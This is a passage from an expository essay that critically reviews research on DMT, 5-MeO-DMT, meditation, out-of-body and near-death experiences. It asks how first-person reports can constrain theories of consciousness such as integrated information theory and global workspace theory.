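The researchers focused on how the experience developed. They sorted what people said into 125 categories, such as whether a space was flat or three-dimensional, and whether the person was inside it or looking in. They then divided each account into phases, treating words like "then" and "after" as signs of a new phase, and compared the sequences of the 21 people whose interviews were complete. A second rater coded part of the material with the same categories and agreed closely with the first (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

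Odd bodily sensations, such as tingling or pressure, usually came first, followed by visual effects and then sounds. In all but one case, a three-dimensional space appeared only with or after bodily effects and at least one other kind, visual or auditory. Nobody reported a presence before both the mixture of senses and the space were there. According to the paper's abstract, presences emerged "only after" these developments, but this is slightly too strong because in some cases they arrived together. People went through 1.8 distinct steps on average, compared with the three they would have gone through if the mixture of senses, the space and the presence had each arrived separately.

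An order like this is more useful to neuroscientists than a list of what people saw. Averaging brain activity across people who saw a giant monkey and people who saw a party of aliens would mean little, because there is no reason to expect the same activity in both. But researchers can align people's recordings at the moment when the space formed, whatever it contained. The order also implies that the activity underlying the sense of space shouldn't begin later than the activity underlying the sense of a presence, which a recording could contradict. Sanders and colleagues conclude that an explanation based only on how brains process other people is probably incomplete, though someone who had only the list of contents might well have accepted it.

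Some of the order is not very surprising. All 21 people had bodily effects, usually early on, so most other effects were bound to come later. A being also can't appear in a landscape before the landscape does, and 82% of those who met presences described them as inhabiting one. The presences that people only felt are therefore the more informative cases.

Events can also come in a fixed order without depending on one another. Presences might need a higher dose of the drug than tingling does. The researchers suggest a slow infusion next, to see whether the order stays the same, but different dose thresholds would produce the same order at any speed. It might be better to hold the dose steady, disrupt the space (for example, by asking someone to open her eyes) and see whether the presence also disappears.

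In Parkinson's disease, people often sense a presence before they have any visual hallucinations. Sanders and colleagues take this to mean that such experiences can arise in more than one way. They may be right, but a patient who senses someone behind her in her kitchen already perceives a three-dimensional space full of sights and sounds, whereas under DMT the ordinary room has often faded and another has to form.

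Expectation probably affects what appears in these experiences more than the order in which it appears. Experienced users are likely to know that people meet "entities" on DMT, and the interviewers were told to focus on presences, so the figure of 17 out of 23 is weak evidence of how common such encounters are. Far fewer people would have expected sounds to arrive late. Memory is a bigger worry for the order, because someone who remembers meeting a being may fill in the place where she met it.

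### Matching the reports to brain recordings

Sanders and colleagues also recorded brain activity, but their paper doesn't compare it with the sequences. Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues had earlier compared interviews with EEG recordings minute by minute in *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG* (2019). They gave 13 people a placebo on one visit and DMT a week later, in doses from 7 to 20 mg. An interviewer who took no part in the EEG analysis spoke to them the day after the drug, then rated how strong the visual, bodily and emotional effects had been in each minute of the recording.

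DMT weakened alpha and beta rhythms and made the signal more complex, and these changes were largest in the minutes that people rated as most intense. Around the peak, slower delta and theta rhythms emerged, which the researchers compare to dreaming sleep. With the interviews, the researchers could also see that visual effects rose and fell with nearly all of these changes, including the slow rhythms, while bodily effects tracked only the fall in beta. The live ratings could not have shown this because they recorded only overall intensity.

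However, alpha also tracked the concentration of DMT in the blood, and two measures that both follow the drug will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. The link between bodily effects and beta only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0496, against a limit of 0.05). The interviewer also had to judge, from what participants remembered a day later, how strong a feeling had been in the sixth minute compared with the seventh. Because the placebo always came first, participants who had worked out what they received on the first visit would have known what to expect on the second.

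A later study, *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI*, also found that alpha fell and complexity rose. Alpha was again weaker when the experience was more intense, and so was beta towards the back of the head. Participants rated intensity during the experience, so the ratings didn't rely on next-day memory, but they can't separate what people saw from what they felt in their bodies.

### 5-MeO-DMT and the loss of content

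A related drug, 5-MeO-DMT, produces less imagery, and users sometimes describe a "void" in which they were awake but perceived nothing. If that description is right, researchers could use the drug to study something like contentless awareness without finding expert meditators. To see how often this happens, Timmermann, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, followed 14 people who already planned to inhale the drug at ceremonies. Six took a synthetic version in the Netherlands, with an average dose of 15.4 mg. The other eight, in Spain, used toad secretions containing an average of 28.7 mg of the drug. The ceremonies' facilitators chose the doses. Participants wore EEG caps and gave interviews of 30 to 60 minutes as soon as the effects had passed.

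The interviews revealed six phases, though nobody had to pass through all of them. Two of these matter most here:

- Six people reached an *abstract* phase, with no body, thoughts or personal story, but some elementary form. One described a rose-coloured pyramid that she or he felt without seeing.
- Four people (29%) reached *everything/nothing*, with no space, time, distinct sensations, thought or self. One called it "whiteness" and said that there was no "controller, or observer".

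Only four of the 14 participants described the emptiest phase, the loss of self and content that makes the drug interesting, and it lasted for only part of their experience. An EEG study without interviews might have attributed its average results to this phase. The questionnaire alone would also have misled the researchers, because scores for "oceanic boundlessness", a scale associated with peak experiences, were higher in the Netherlands, while participants in Spain described the emptiest phase more often in interviews.

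The brain recordings showed weaker alpha across the head and weaker beta towards the back. The researchers saw no obvious difference in the recordings between people who had lost the self completely and those who had kept some of it. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because five recordings were unusable and the researchers had to average the rest over five minutes, during which people passed through several phases at different times.

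Like meditators, people who took the drug describe the absence of a self, and often light and bliss. But "everything" and "nothing" might have opposite causes. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that the drug may produce so much content that people can no longer pick anything out, much as overlapping print can turn a page black. If so, the resemblance to an emptied mind would be superficial, and brain activity should become more varied in this state. They didn't test this prediction because muscle activity could have distorted the measure in such an uncontrolled setting.

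Dose also makes the reports harder to interpret. Five of the eight people in Spain had moments around the peak that they could barely recall or couldn't recall at all, while nobody in the Netherlands did. A higher dose may make the emptiest phase more likely to occur but also more likely to be forgotten. In those moments, the five may have been aware of nothing in particular or they may have been unconscious, and we can't tell which from the interviews. An expert meditator, by contrast, can enter the state repeatedly and learn to describe it.

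Brain rhythms wouldn't easily settle the question either. *Vigilance state dissociation induced by 5-MeO-DMT in mice* reports that mice given the drug showed slow waves typical of non-REM sleep while they were plainly awake. A scientist who saw only the recording of those waves might have concluded that the mice were asleep.

### Losing the body, or only its edges

Beta rhythms weakened under both drugs, as they did when meditators dissolved the boundary between themselves and the world. But *Body image phenomenology in reports of psychedelic and meditative experiences* (Väyrynen, Strid and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that drugs and meditation change the experience of the body in the same way. The researchers analysed online survey responses from 117 psychedelic users and 62 meditators, who described their most personally meaningful psychedelic or meditative experience.

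| What people described | Psychedelics | Meditation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the body, or the sense of being in it | 27% | 13% |
| Losing the body's boundaries while still feeling present in it | 5% | 26% |
| Heightened awareness of the body | 25% | 15% |

Someone who feels that their body has vanished and someone who no longer feels bounded by their skin might both tick "my sense of my body changed". The written accounts show which experience a person had, but so far a drop in beta power does not. The survey included no brain recordings, so nobody knows whether a more specific brain measure would.

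These are memories of experiences that people chose because they mattered, and 42% of the meditators' experiences were more than five years old. Väyrynen and colleagues say the themes describe people's later accounts, which may differ from what happened at the time. What people had learned also influenced what they reported. Only four people described their bodies as constantly changing, and all four practised Vipassana, where impermanence is a central teaching. The two raters agreed only moderately (0.50) on who had lost the sense of boundaries but still sensed their body, the category where the groups differed most.

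Dose may also matter. Large doses of psychedelics can make people lose all sense of their bodies, and the survey's analysis didn't account for dose. The meditators were also older and had fewer signs of eating disorders, so the two groups may have experienced their bodies differently before they began meditating or taking psychedelics.

### What out-of-body experiences take apart

"Losing the body" still covers several different things. Väyrynen and colleagues had to put floating, leaving the body and having no body into a single category, because many accounts were too short to separate them. Experiments on out-of-body experiences have tried to do better. They distinguish four parts of the ordinary sense of having a body:

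- *Ownership* is the sense that this body is mine.
- *Agency* is the sense that I am the one moving it.
- *Self-location* is where I seem to be.
- *Perspective* is the point from which I seem to look at the world.

People ordinarily feel, all at once, that their body is theirs, that they are located in it, that they see from it and that they can move it. In a typical out-of-body experience, a patient seems to float near the ceiling and look down at her body on the bed. She may still recognise the body as hers, but she no longer seems to be located in it or to see from it, and she may have no sense of being able to move it.

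In 2002 Olaf Blanke and colleagues described a woman with epilepsy whose doctors were stimulating her brain through implanted electrodes before surgery. A weak current near the right temporo-parietal junction made her feel that she was sinking into the bed or falling. With a stronger current she felt light, seemed to float near the ceiling and saw only her legs and lower trunk from above.

In 2007 Dirk De Ridder and colleagues reported a different result in a man whose tinnitus they were treating with electrodes implanted in the same region. He felt that he was about half a metre behind his body and to the left, but he still saw the room from his ordinary viewpoint. Only his report could show this, because neither the current nor the electrodes' position indicates where a person feels they are.

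Virtual reality can produce milder versions of out-of-body experiences in healthy people. In 2007, Bigna Lenggenhager, Blanke, Metzinger and a colleague filmed volunteers from behind and used a headset to show them their own backs a couple of metres ahead. When volunteers felt a stroke on the back and saw it at the same moment, many felt to some extent that the body in front was theirs. When asked afterwards to walk back to where they had stood, they tended to stop too far forward, towards the virtual body. In the same year, Henrik Ehrsson made touches seem to land on an unseen body at the cameras' position. His volunteers felt that they were sitting there, looking at their real bodies from behind.

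Silvio Ionta, Blanke and colleagues added brain scans in 2011. Volunteers lay on their backs and saw the same images while a robot stroked them. Some felt they were looking up at the body in the picture, and others felt they were looking down on it. Activity at the temporo-parietal junction varied with where people felt they were, but differently in the two groups. If the researchers hadn't asked about perspective, they could have averaged the two patterns together and missed the effect.

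The sense of agency can also change. In 2014, Blanke's group asked blindfolded volunteers to move a lever in front of them while a robot copied the movement on their backs. When the robot's touch lagged by half a second, some felt that somebody else was standing behind them and touching them. The feeling resembles, in a milder form, the presences that people meet on DMT, but it came from a mismatch between movement and touch, without any drug.

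Eleven of the 21 people in Sanders's analysis of DMT experiences lost all awareness of their bodies for a time. People could be fully immersed in a three-dimensional environment whether or not this happened, so a person may feel located somewhere without feeling that any body is there.

The stimulation results come from a few patients with unusual brains or with electrodes in place for medical reasons. Virtual-reality illusions are much weaker than spontaneous out-of-body experiences, and few volunteers forget they are wearing a headset. Expectation may also influence what volunteers report. In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues found that people who respond readily to imaginative suggestion report stronger rubber-hand illusions, and the same may be true of full-body illusions. Comparing synchronous with delayed stroking controls for expectation only if volunteers can't guess which is supposed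 to produce the illusion.

### Near-death experiences

People who survive a cardiac arrest sometimes report leaving their bodies, seeing a bright light, meeting the dead or feeling a deep peace. Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) report in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* that between 10% and 23% of survivors describe a near-death experience. Koch (2023) explains in *Do not go gently into that good night* that a person loses consciousness within seconds of the heart stopping, and that the EEG soon goes flat. Yet survivors describe vivid events that seem to them to have happened during that time.

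The largest recent study of awareness during cardiac arrest was *Awareness during resuscitation II* (2023), led by Sam Parnia. The researchers followed 567 people who had a cardiac arrest in hospital, and displayed a hidden image and played sounds during resuscitation. Fifty-three survived, and 28 of them gave interviews. Eleven of those interviewed had memories suggesting some consciousness. According to *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, the researchers classified six of these memories as transcendent experiences of the near-death kind and three as more like dreams. Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the sound.

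EEG recordings from the project showed delta, theta and alpha rhythms returning as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although the brain was still very short of oxygen. NYU Langone, Parnia's institution, says that nearly 40% of patients had normal or nearly normal brain activity at some point, and that four in ten survivors recalled some degree of consciousness. These figures don't show that the patients with memories were the ones whose rhythms returned. But the recordings do show that a brain can recover some organised activity during resuscitation, so a memory from that period doesn't have to mean that the patient had an experience without brain activity.

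In *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (2023), Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues analysed EEGs from four comatose patients who died after their families agreed to withdraw life support. In two of them, gamma activity rose within seconds of the ventilator being removed, increasing between two-fold and 391-fold depending on the region. Activity also became more coordinated around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, an area some researchers consider especially important for consciousness.

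The rise began while the patients' hearts were still beating, though some of the later activity came as the heart was failing. It therefore doesn't by itself show what a brain does after the heart has stopped. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* discusses an 87-year-old man whose gamma activity also rose sharply in the 30 seconds before cardiac arrest. *Between life and death* reports that in rats the burst came within 30 seconds after cardiac arrest.

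Both of Xu's patients with a surge had a history of seizures. The researchers found no sign of a seizure in their last hours but couldn't rule one out deep in the brain. Movement probably exaggerated the rise in one patient and muscle activity exaggerated it in the other, although it remained after the researchers removed the muscle signals. More importantly, neither patient lived to say whether she had experienced anything. Xu and colleagues accept this and say that the surge may be a pathological effect of dying. They also suggest that the data provide a possible signature of out-of-body experience, which goes well beyond what the evidence from these two patients supports.

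Martial and colleagues combine such findings into a model. When blood flow fails, oxygen falls, carbon dioxide builds up and neurons become more excitable, which releases large amounts of several neurotransmitters. In suffocating rats, serotonin in the brain rose to 100 or 200 times its usual level. One type of serotonin receptor has calming effects and might explain the peace, while another, which psychedelics also activate, might explain the visions. Martial and colleagues allow that some features, such as the sense of reaching a point of no return, may partly come from how people interpret the experience after they recover.

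Bruce Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova of the University of Virginia dispute it. They argue that neurological hallucinations usually involve one sense and soon fade from memory, while near-death experiences involve several and stay vivid for decades, according to UVA School of Medicine's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* (2026). The drug studies count against this argument, because everyone in Sanders's analysis had bodily effects as well as visual ones, and nearly a quarter of the psychedelic experiences reported in the body-image survey were more than five years old.

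Greyson and Pehlivanova have a better case on out-of-body experiences. De Ridder's patient felt displaced but never saw his own body, and Martial and colleagues claim only that the effects of stimulation resemble the early stages of these experiences. Xu and colleagues are less careful and write that stimulation "reliably induced" them in epilepsy patients. But Greyson and Pehlivanova also say that stimulation has never produced an out-of-body perspective, which is hard to reconcile with the woman who saw her legs from above. They add that it has never let anyone accurately perceive things their eyes couldn't see. Hidden images are meant to test whether spontaneous experiences do that. Nobody in Parnia's study identified one, but the test was very small, with only six near-death experiences among the survivors.

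The model is still mostly an inference. Nobody has measured serotonin in a person during a near-death experience, and the resemblance between near-death and drug experiences doesn't establish that they have the same cause. Martial and colleagues also set aside theories on which the mind can leave the body, partly because neuroscientists assume that experience arises from the brain. That is a reasonable way to build a neuroscientific model, but a model that starts from this assumption can't be evidence against those theories.

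Survivors' reports are the main reason to connect the late rhythms and gamma surges in failing brains with visions or peace, but they don't establish when the experiences happened. A memory might come from the last seconds before fainting, a brief recovery during resuscitation or the hours of waking up. People in Western countries have also known what a near-death experience is supposed to include since Raymond Moody's 1975 bestseller. *What happens in the brain when we die?* describes a study in which ten people who recalled their near-death experiences showed more theta and delta activity. The researchers took this as a sign that people were remembering events rather than things they had imagined. Even if that is right, it doesn't show when the events took place.

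Some operations require surgeons to cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation on purpose, so the timing is known in advance. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* examines whether it is feasible to look for awareness in these patients. Anaesthesia would complicate the results, but researchers could play a different sound in each phase of the operation. If a patient later recognised one of the sounds, researchers would at least know when that memory formed.

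## Can these reports constrain theories of consciousness?

A report constrains a theory of consciousness if it rules something out or makes the theory harder to believe. It can do this in several ways, some of which require the report to be more accurate than others.

- *Something to explain.* Some meditators report contentless awareness. A complete theory has to explain why they do, even if they are mistaken.
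- *A counterexample.* If a theory implies that every experience belongs to a self, a single experience without a self refutes it, but only if the person has described it correctly.
- *A structure to match.* If a three-dimensional space forms before or together with a presence under DMT, an account of the brain activity behind the two has to fit that order.
- *A choice between predictions.* Two theories may both be compatible with a report that one of them makes much more likely. The report then favours that theory without refuting the other.

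Most scientific evidence works in the last of these ways, and simple arithmetic shows how much it depends on how accurately people report.

### What one report is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that theory A implies that contentless awareness occurs in 60% of expert meditators' sessions, while theory B implies that it never occurs. Suppose also that experts always recognise the state when they are in it, but misdescribe other states, such as drowsiness or a faint daydream, as contentless 30% of the time.

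If A is true, 60% of sessions lead to a correct report. Of the other 40%, three in ten lead to a mistaken one, so the chance of a report is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72. If B is true, every report is mistaken, and the chance of a report is 0.30. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.72 / 0.30, or 2.4 to 1 in favour of A.

| Other states misdescribed as contentless | Chance of a report if A is true | Chance of a report if B is true | Ratio |
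|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.05 | 12.4 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.30 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.3 to 1 |

Suppose someone gives theory A a 10% chance of being true, and theory B is the only alternative. After one meditator's report that favors A, she should raise that to about 21% if such reports are wrong 30% of the time, or to about 68% if they are wrong 5% of the time. How strongly the same report supports A therefore depends on how reliable such reports are.

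More reports help only if people make their mistakes independently. Two independent reports at the 30% rate would favour A by nearly 6 to 1. But if a teacher has taught twenty students to call drowsiness "pure awareness", the twentieth report adds almost nothing to the first.

Nobody knows how often people misdescribe other experiences as pure awareness. *Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation* describes a design that might help to estimate this. Thirty-three experienced practitioners meditated while a matched group counted silently, and the researchers tracked the intensity of pure awareness in both groups with temporal experience tracing. The meditators reported more of it, however long they had practised. Someone who is counting has numbers in mind, so any pure awareness that the counters report is probably a misdescription. Their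 reports are a rough guide at best, because people without training may not use the phrase as experts do.

### Four theories and a state with nothing in it

According to *global workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for memory, speech and planning. A conscious state with no content is hard for this theory to explain, because there seems to be nothing to broadcast. Its defenders can say that a meditator who reports such a state still had something in mind, such as the intention to stay alert, and overlooked it.

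A little evidence supports this reply. In *Content-Free Awareness*, Winter, LeVan and colleagues (2020) recorded one expert meditator with EEG and a brain scanner. During the state the meditator described as free of content, connections strengthened within a network that directs attention and weakened in part of a network associated with mind-wandering. The researchers took this as a sign that the meditator was actively keeping perceptions and thoughts out. If so, the brain was performing a task, and a workspace theorist can say that the task supplied the content. But stronger connections in an attention network don't show that the brain was broadcasting anything.

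According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious because the person also has a representation of it. Seeing red is conscious, for example, because the person also represents herself as seeing red. Reports of experience without a self look like counterexamples to any version in which this second representation has to include the person. Defenders usually reply that the second representation isn't itself conscious, so nobody should expect to notice the self in it. Some defenders also allow a higher-order representation to occur when there is no first-order state for it to represent. On that view, awareness without content could be just the representation "I am aware." These replies are consistent, but they leave it unclear what a meditator could say that would count against the theory.

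Integrated information theory (IIT) is the theory most vulnerable to these reports. Its supporters first use introspection to find properties of every experience, then ask what a physical system would need in order to have matching properties, according to *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026). One of these properties is composition, meaning that every experience consists of distinguishable parts and the relations between them. A single experience without parts would therefore refute an axiom of the theory.

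Defenders of IIT can answer that an experience without objects may still feel spacious or seem to last. Hendren and colleagues treat the feeling of extended space as a rich structure in its own right, even though people seldom notice it. This answer would cover many meditators' reports, but not the emptiest phase Timmermann and colleagues found with 5-MeO-DMT, which lacked space and time too. An IIT theorist could still reasonably wait for evidence from more than four people.

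*Predictive processing* theorists hold that the brain constantly guesses at the causes of its signals, and that experience reflects its best guesses. They have little trouble explaining the loss of self, since they regard the self as another guess, which the brain could stop making. Awareness without content is harder to explain, because on their view there should always be some guess. In *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020), Metzinger hypothesizes that the brain models its own wakefulness. If so, "contentless" awareness does have a content, namely being awake.

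Metzinger's version has the advantage of being falsifiable. He points out that if this simple, pure awareness underlies all other experience, the brain activity behind it must be integrated with the activity behind every other conscious state. Suppose researchers found activity that reliably accompanied pure awareness but disappeared whenever the meditator looked at a kettle. Then either that activity isn't the basis of pure awareness, or pure awareness isn't part of seeing a kettle.

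So far, the reports haven't refuted any of these theories. They have usefully forced theorists to define "content", but each group can choose a definition that suits its own theory.

### Vivid awareness in a quiet cortex

Defenders of IIT, unlike most other theorists, predict that vivid consciousness is possible when very little is happening in the cortex. This is because they identify an experience with how parts of a network can affect one another, and even silent neurons contribute to this if they are able to fire.

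Melanie Boly, Giulio Tononi, who originated IIT, and colleagues tested this on a vivid form of contentless awareness that they call pure presence. According to *Establish That Human Consciousness Can Be Vividly Present*, the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's description of Boly's project, the hypothesis is that in this state most neurons in the part of the brain that supports consciousness should be inactive or firing at low background levels.

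The researchers used 256 scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of long-term Zen and Vajrayana (Tibetan Buddhist) meditators at closed retreats. For comparison, the meditators also let their minds wander, watched a film, imagined the same film, thought actively, practised a more open kind of meditation, and rested with their eyes open or closed. In the preliminary results, gamma activity was lower during pure presence than in any of these conditions. The decrease was most consistent towards the back of the head, where IIT's supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness. Delta activity also decreased, so the meditators were probably not falling asleep.

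The study is stronger because the same pattern appeared in two traditions that train people differently. Theorists also rarely predict something this surprising about an altered state before looking for it. But scalp electrodes can't show that most neurons are firing at background levels. They show that a rhythm associated with neural activity became weaker, and relaxed muscles can also reduce the signal in the gamma range.

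A more serious problem is that other theorists would expect much the same recording. Whichever theory is true, someone who sees, hears and thinks less should have less of the associated brain activity. IIT differs from its rivals mainly over whether the experience could remain vivid as that activity fell. The argument therefore depends on the meditators' judgement of how vivid the state was, for which there is no independent check. If by "vivid" they partly mean "peaceful and memorable", their reports pose little difficulty for workspace theory.

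People who describe such a state also may not all be in the same one. Slow theta rhythms became stronger in Winter's expert, but weaker in the meditators who tried to empty their minds in *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*. The difference might come from the comparison conditions, or from two different states described in similar words.

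Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous suspension and reset of consciousness*, compared theories by studying three meditators who said they could suspend consciousness completely for a planned period. Each spent about 45 minutes attempting this in a very powerful scanner, in three sessions. Local activity became more coordinated in visual areas and less so in parts of the thalamus. Sensory and higher-level networks also became more distinct from each other, whereas Yang and colleagues had expected them to become less distinct if IIT was correct. They conclude that the results challenge IIT, limit what workspace theorists can claim and support active inference, a version of predictive processing.

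The reports can't constrain theories of consciousness very much. Nobody can signal that they are unconscious, so the researchers didn't mark when the state began, and each session started with ordinary meditation. The questionnaire asked what the state was typically like for each person, not what had happened in the scanner, and two of the three completed it after data collection had ended. All three also said that they usually experience awareness without an object as they come out. The recordings may therefore combine meditation, unconsciousness and contentless awareness, and the theories imply quite different things about each. The distinctness of two networks is also only a very indirect measure of integrated information.

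### The 2025 test of two theories

The most careful comparison of theories so far did not involve altered states. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of both theories agreed beforehand with neutral researchers on what would count as failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

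The study had 256 participants, including 34 people with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their brains. All participants looked at clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw certain targets.

The theories differ over what should happen in the brain while a picture stays on the screen. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, with the information stored without sustained activity in between. IIT's supporters predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the person saw the picture, along with lasting synchrony between visual areas there.

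Each theory did badly on a central prediction. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts. Prefrontal activity did distinguish faces from objects but carried little or no information about which way a face was turned, although people could plainly see this. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active as long as the picture was shown, as IIT's supporters had predicted, but the synchrony they expected was brief or absent. The researchers had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, so they might have missed some of this synchrony.

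The participants never described what they experienced. The researchers assumed that people see a picture for as long as it is in front of them and that their experience changes when it disappears. Both assumptions are reasonable and important to the result. The missing second burst is a problem for workspace theory because experience has obviously changed when the picture disappears. Lived experience does constrain the theory here, but this change was so easy to establish that the researchers didn't need to interview anyone.

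Ferrante and colleagues accept that their approach "falls short" of capturing the full richness of experience. They didn't test loss of the sense of self or awareness that seems to have no content, and they didn't compare consciousness with unconsciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a companion project in monkeys and mice, which can't describe their experiences.

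Trained reports would be most useful where the pictures gave the least information. For example, people could describe whether a face seems equally clear throughout the 1.5 seconds, or whether after the first moment they only sense that it is still there. Information about which way a face was turned faded from the recordings after about half a second. If people's experience of that detail fades too, the result is much less of a problem for IIT.

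### Room for escape

Ferrante and colleagues point out that each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a claim about where in the brain it applies. After an unfavorable result, theorists can change the claim about location and keep the core. They can also change their assumptions about how accurate reports are. In the invented example, a supporter of theory B can say that meditators misdescribe their states 70% of the time, not 30%, which nearly eliminates the evidence against B.

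She can legitimately use the higher figure if she has independent support for it, such as evidence that drowsy meditators often claim to have been in the state. If she chose it only to rescue her theory, other people have no reason to accept it. The sensible remedy is to agree in advance on what would count as a misdescription, using the approach the adversarial project took with brain data.

A theory that makes no prediction is harder to deal with than one defended with a bad excuse. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) review what theorists have committed themselves to and argue that a measurement can decide between theories only if they make opposed predictions about it. Most measurements of contentless awareness don't meet this condition because theorists haven't mentioned them. Nobody has derived a figure like the example's 60% from an actual theory,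 so for now there is usually no ratio to calculate.

Reports are also limited to what people noticed and remembered. Bitbol doubts that whatever people can't report is unconscious. If he is right to doubt this, reports are less useful for testing theories. On some views, activity within sensory areas is enough for experience, even if the person never has access to that experience. Reports can't confirm such experiences, and a lack of reports isn't evidence against them.

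The limit also biases the reports towards workspace theory. To describe contentless awareness afterwards, the woman on retreat must have retained something about it that became available to memory and speech. So every reported case involved the kind of access that workspace theorists say consciousness requires, if only as the state was ending. If there were cases with no access at all, nobody could report them. A large collection of reports would therefore look rather like support for workspace theory even if the theory were false.

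### Must the brain resemble the experience?

The structure of an experience can constrain theories of consciousness only if we have reason to expect a similar structure in the brain. Roberts (2017) argues in *Phenomenological constraints* that if an explanation tells us what an experience consists of, and not merely what led to it, the parts and relations it mentions should strongly resemble the structure of the experience as we best describe it. The resemblance can vary in degree, and a closer one makes for a better explanation, other things being equal. Roberts's reason is that scientists more readily accept that two things are one when they share a structure. The claim that pain is a certain brain process seems arbitrary, but somewhat less so if the two have the same parts in the same arrangement.

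One objection is that a representation doesn't have to resemble what it represents. A wall calendar, for example, shows a whole year at once. Similarly, workspace theorists hold that two short bursts of brain activity can support an experience that continues without a break between them. Varela's account of the experienced present assumes instead that the timing of brain activity matches the timing of experience. The 2025 results count against the particular bursts that workspace theorists predicted, but they don't settle the disagreement, because the brain might represent duration in some other way that doesn't require equally long activity.

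Neurophenomenal structuralists have a better argument for a more limited kind of resemblance. They hold that we can describe an experience only by its relations to others, as when we say that blue is more like purple than orange, and that the brain states involved stand in similar relations. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) explains how researchers find these relations. People repeatedly judge which of two colours is closer to a third, and a computer arranges the colours so that similar ones lie close together, which produces a ring. A theory of colour vision has to account for this ring, which nobody could have discovered from physics alone because wavelengths of light form a line.

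Paßler and Doerig add that finding a brain pattern that matches the structure of experience isn't enough, because in a system as complicated as a brain, some pattern will match almost any structure by accident. If people's judgements reveal how their experiences are related, the matching brain pattern must help to produce those judgements in a way that preserves the relations. For example, the rest of the brain must be able to use the relative closeness of its states for blue and purple. This partly answers Grush's complaint that Varela inferred too much from a resemblance. It gives researchers a reason to prefer one resemblance to another, though it doesn't explain why there is any experience.

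It also conflicts with IIT. Paßler and Doerig argue that patterns of activity can meet their conditions but anatomical wiring and causal structure can't, and IIT's supporters identify causal structure with experience. Hendren and colleagues think that similarity judgements capture an experience only from outside, through its relations to other experiences, whereas IIT is about what a single experience is in itself. They still recommend such judgements as a supplement, because comparing two experiences takes less memory and skill than describing one.

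Quick comparisons are also less prone than long interviews to the errors found in choice blindness and similar experiments. But this approach works best for experiences with many parts to compare, and contentless awareness has hardly any. Researchers could still ask people whether the state was more like dreamless sleep, a clear sky or resting with closed eyes. With enough of these judgements, they could work out whether people who use the same words had been in similar states. That would be more useful at this stage than further argument about whether "nothing" is a kind of content.

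### Is Bitbol's constraint reciprocal?

Tirumalasetti writes that under Varela's reciprocal constraints, researchers treat neither first-person reports nor neuroscientific data as ground truth. Bitbol assigns such constraints to the mild version of neurophenomenology. He defends the radical version and says neuroscientific data shouldn't be able to give a "compelling verdict" on experience.

This could mean only that no recording is decisive by itself. The meditator says she was aware all night. If researchers had woken many people during the same pattern of brain activity, and nearly all said they had been experiencing nothing, her claim would be less likely than before, though she might still be an exception. A radical neurophenomenologist who accepts this still has a reciprocal constraint, but has also accepted that brain data can count against a description.

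Bitbol's remark that recordings are "of little help" with dreamless sleep suggests a stricter view, on which brain data should never lower our confidence in a careful description. Reports could still count against theories, but they would be weaker evidence, and neuroscientists would have a good reason to ignore them. Researchers can lower the error rate only if they can find the errors, and for altered states a brain recording is one of the few outside checks. In the invented example, losing that check could reduce the ratio from 12.4:1 to 2.4:1.

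He could compromise by using brain data to raise questions that only the person may answer. An experimenter might say, "Something changed here. Did you notice anything?" and accept whatever the person replied. This works quite well when she can have the experience again and look more closely, as the patients using BrainTV could, but badly when she is recalling a few minutes on a retreat last spring. If her answer stands whatever the recordings show, the experimenter can use them to prompt her but not to correct her.

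Bitbol's own distinction between an experience and its interpretation offers a better solution. "I was aware from two until three" and "there was nothing in my awareness" are both judgements about the night, made in the morning. He already accepts that such judgements can be wrong, so he could let brain data count against them without calling any experience an illusion. Reports and brain data would then constrain each other again. But a theory can only be tested against what people say about an experience, so all the evidence a theorist can use would be open to correction. Brain data still couldn't count against the experience itself, and for the same reason the experience couldn't count for or against any theory.

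## Can an altered state show what exists?

The woman on retreat could be right about everything she experienced and still be wrong about what it showed her. Her report that "for a few minutes there was awareness, with no objects and no self" describes part of one morning, while the claim that "awareness without objects or self is the nature of being" also covers the hours when she is washing up, other people's lives and presumably inanimate objects. Bitbol needs to justify the step from her report to that broader claim. More recordings of meditators won't justify it, because Bitbol and a physicalist can accept the same report and the same recording and still disagree.

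### The feeling of knowing

People who have been in an altered state often say that they saw how things are directly, without inferring it. William James called this "noetic quality", the sense that an experience has given you knowledge as well as a feeling. Jylkkä (2024), in *Naturalism and the hard problem of mysticism in psychedelic science*, quotes the early psychedelic researcher Walter Pahnke, who described the white light of his first LSD trip as "absolutely self validating".

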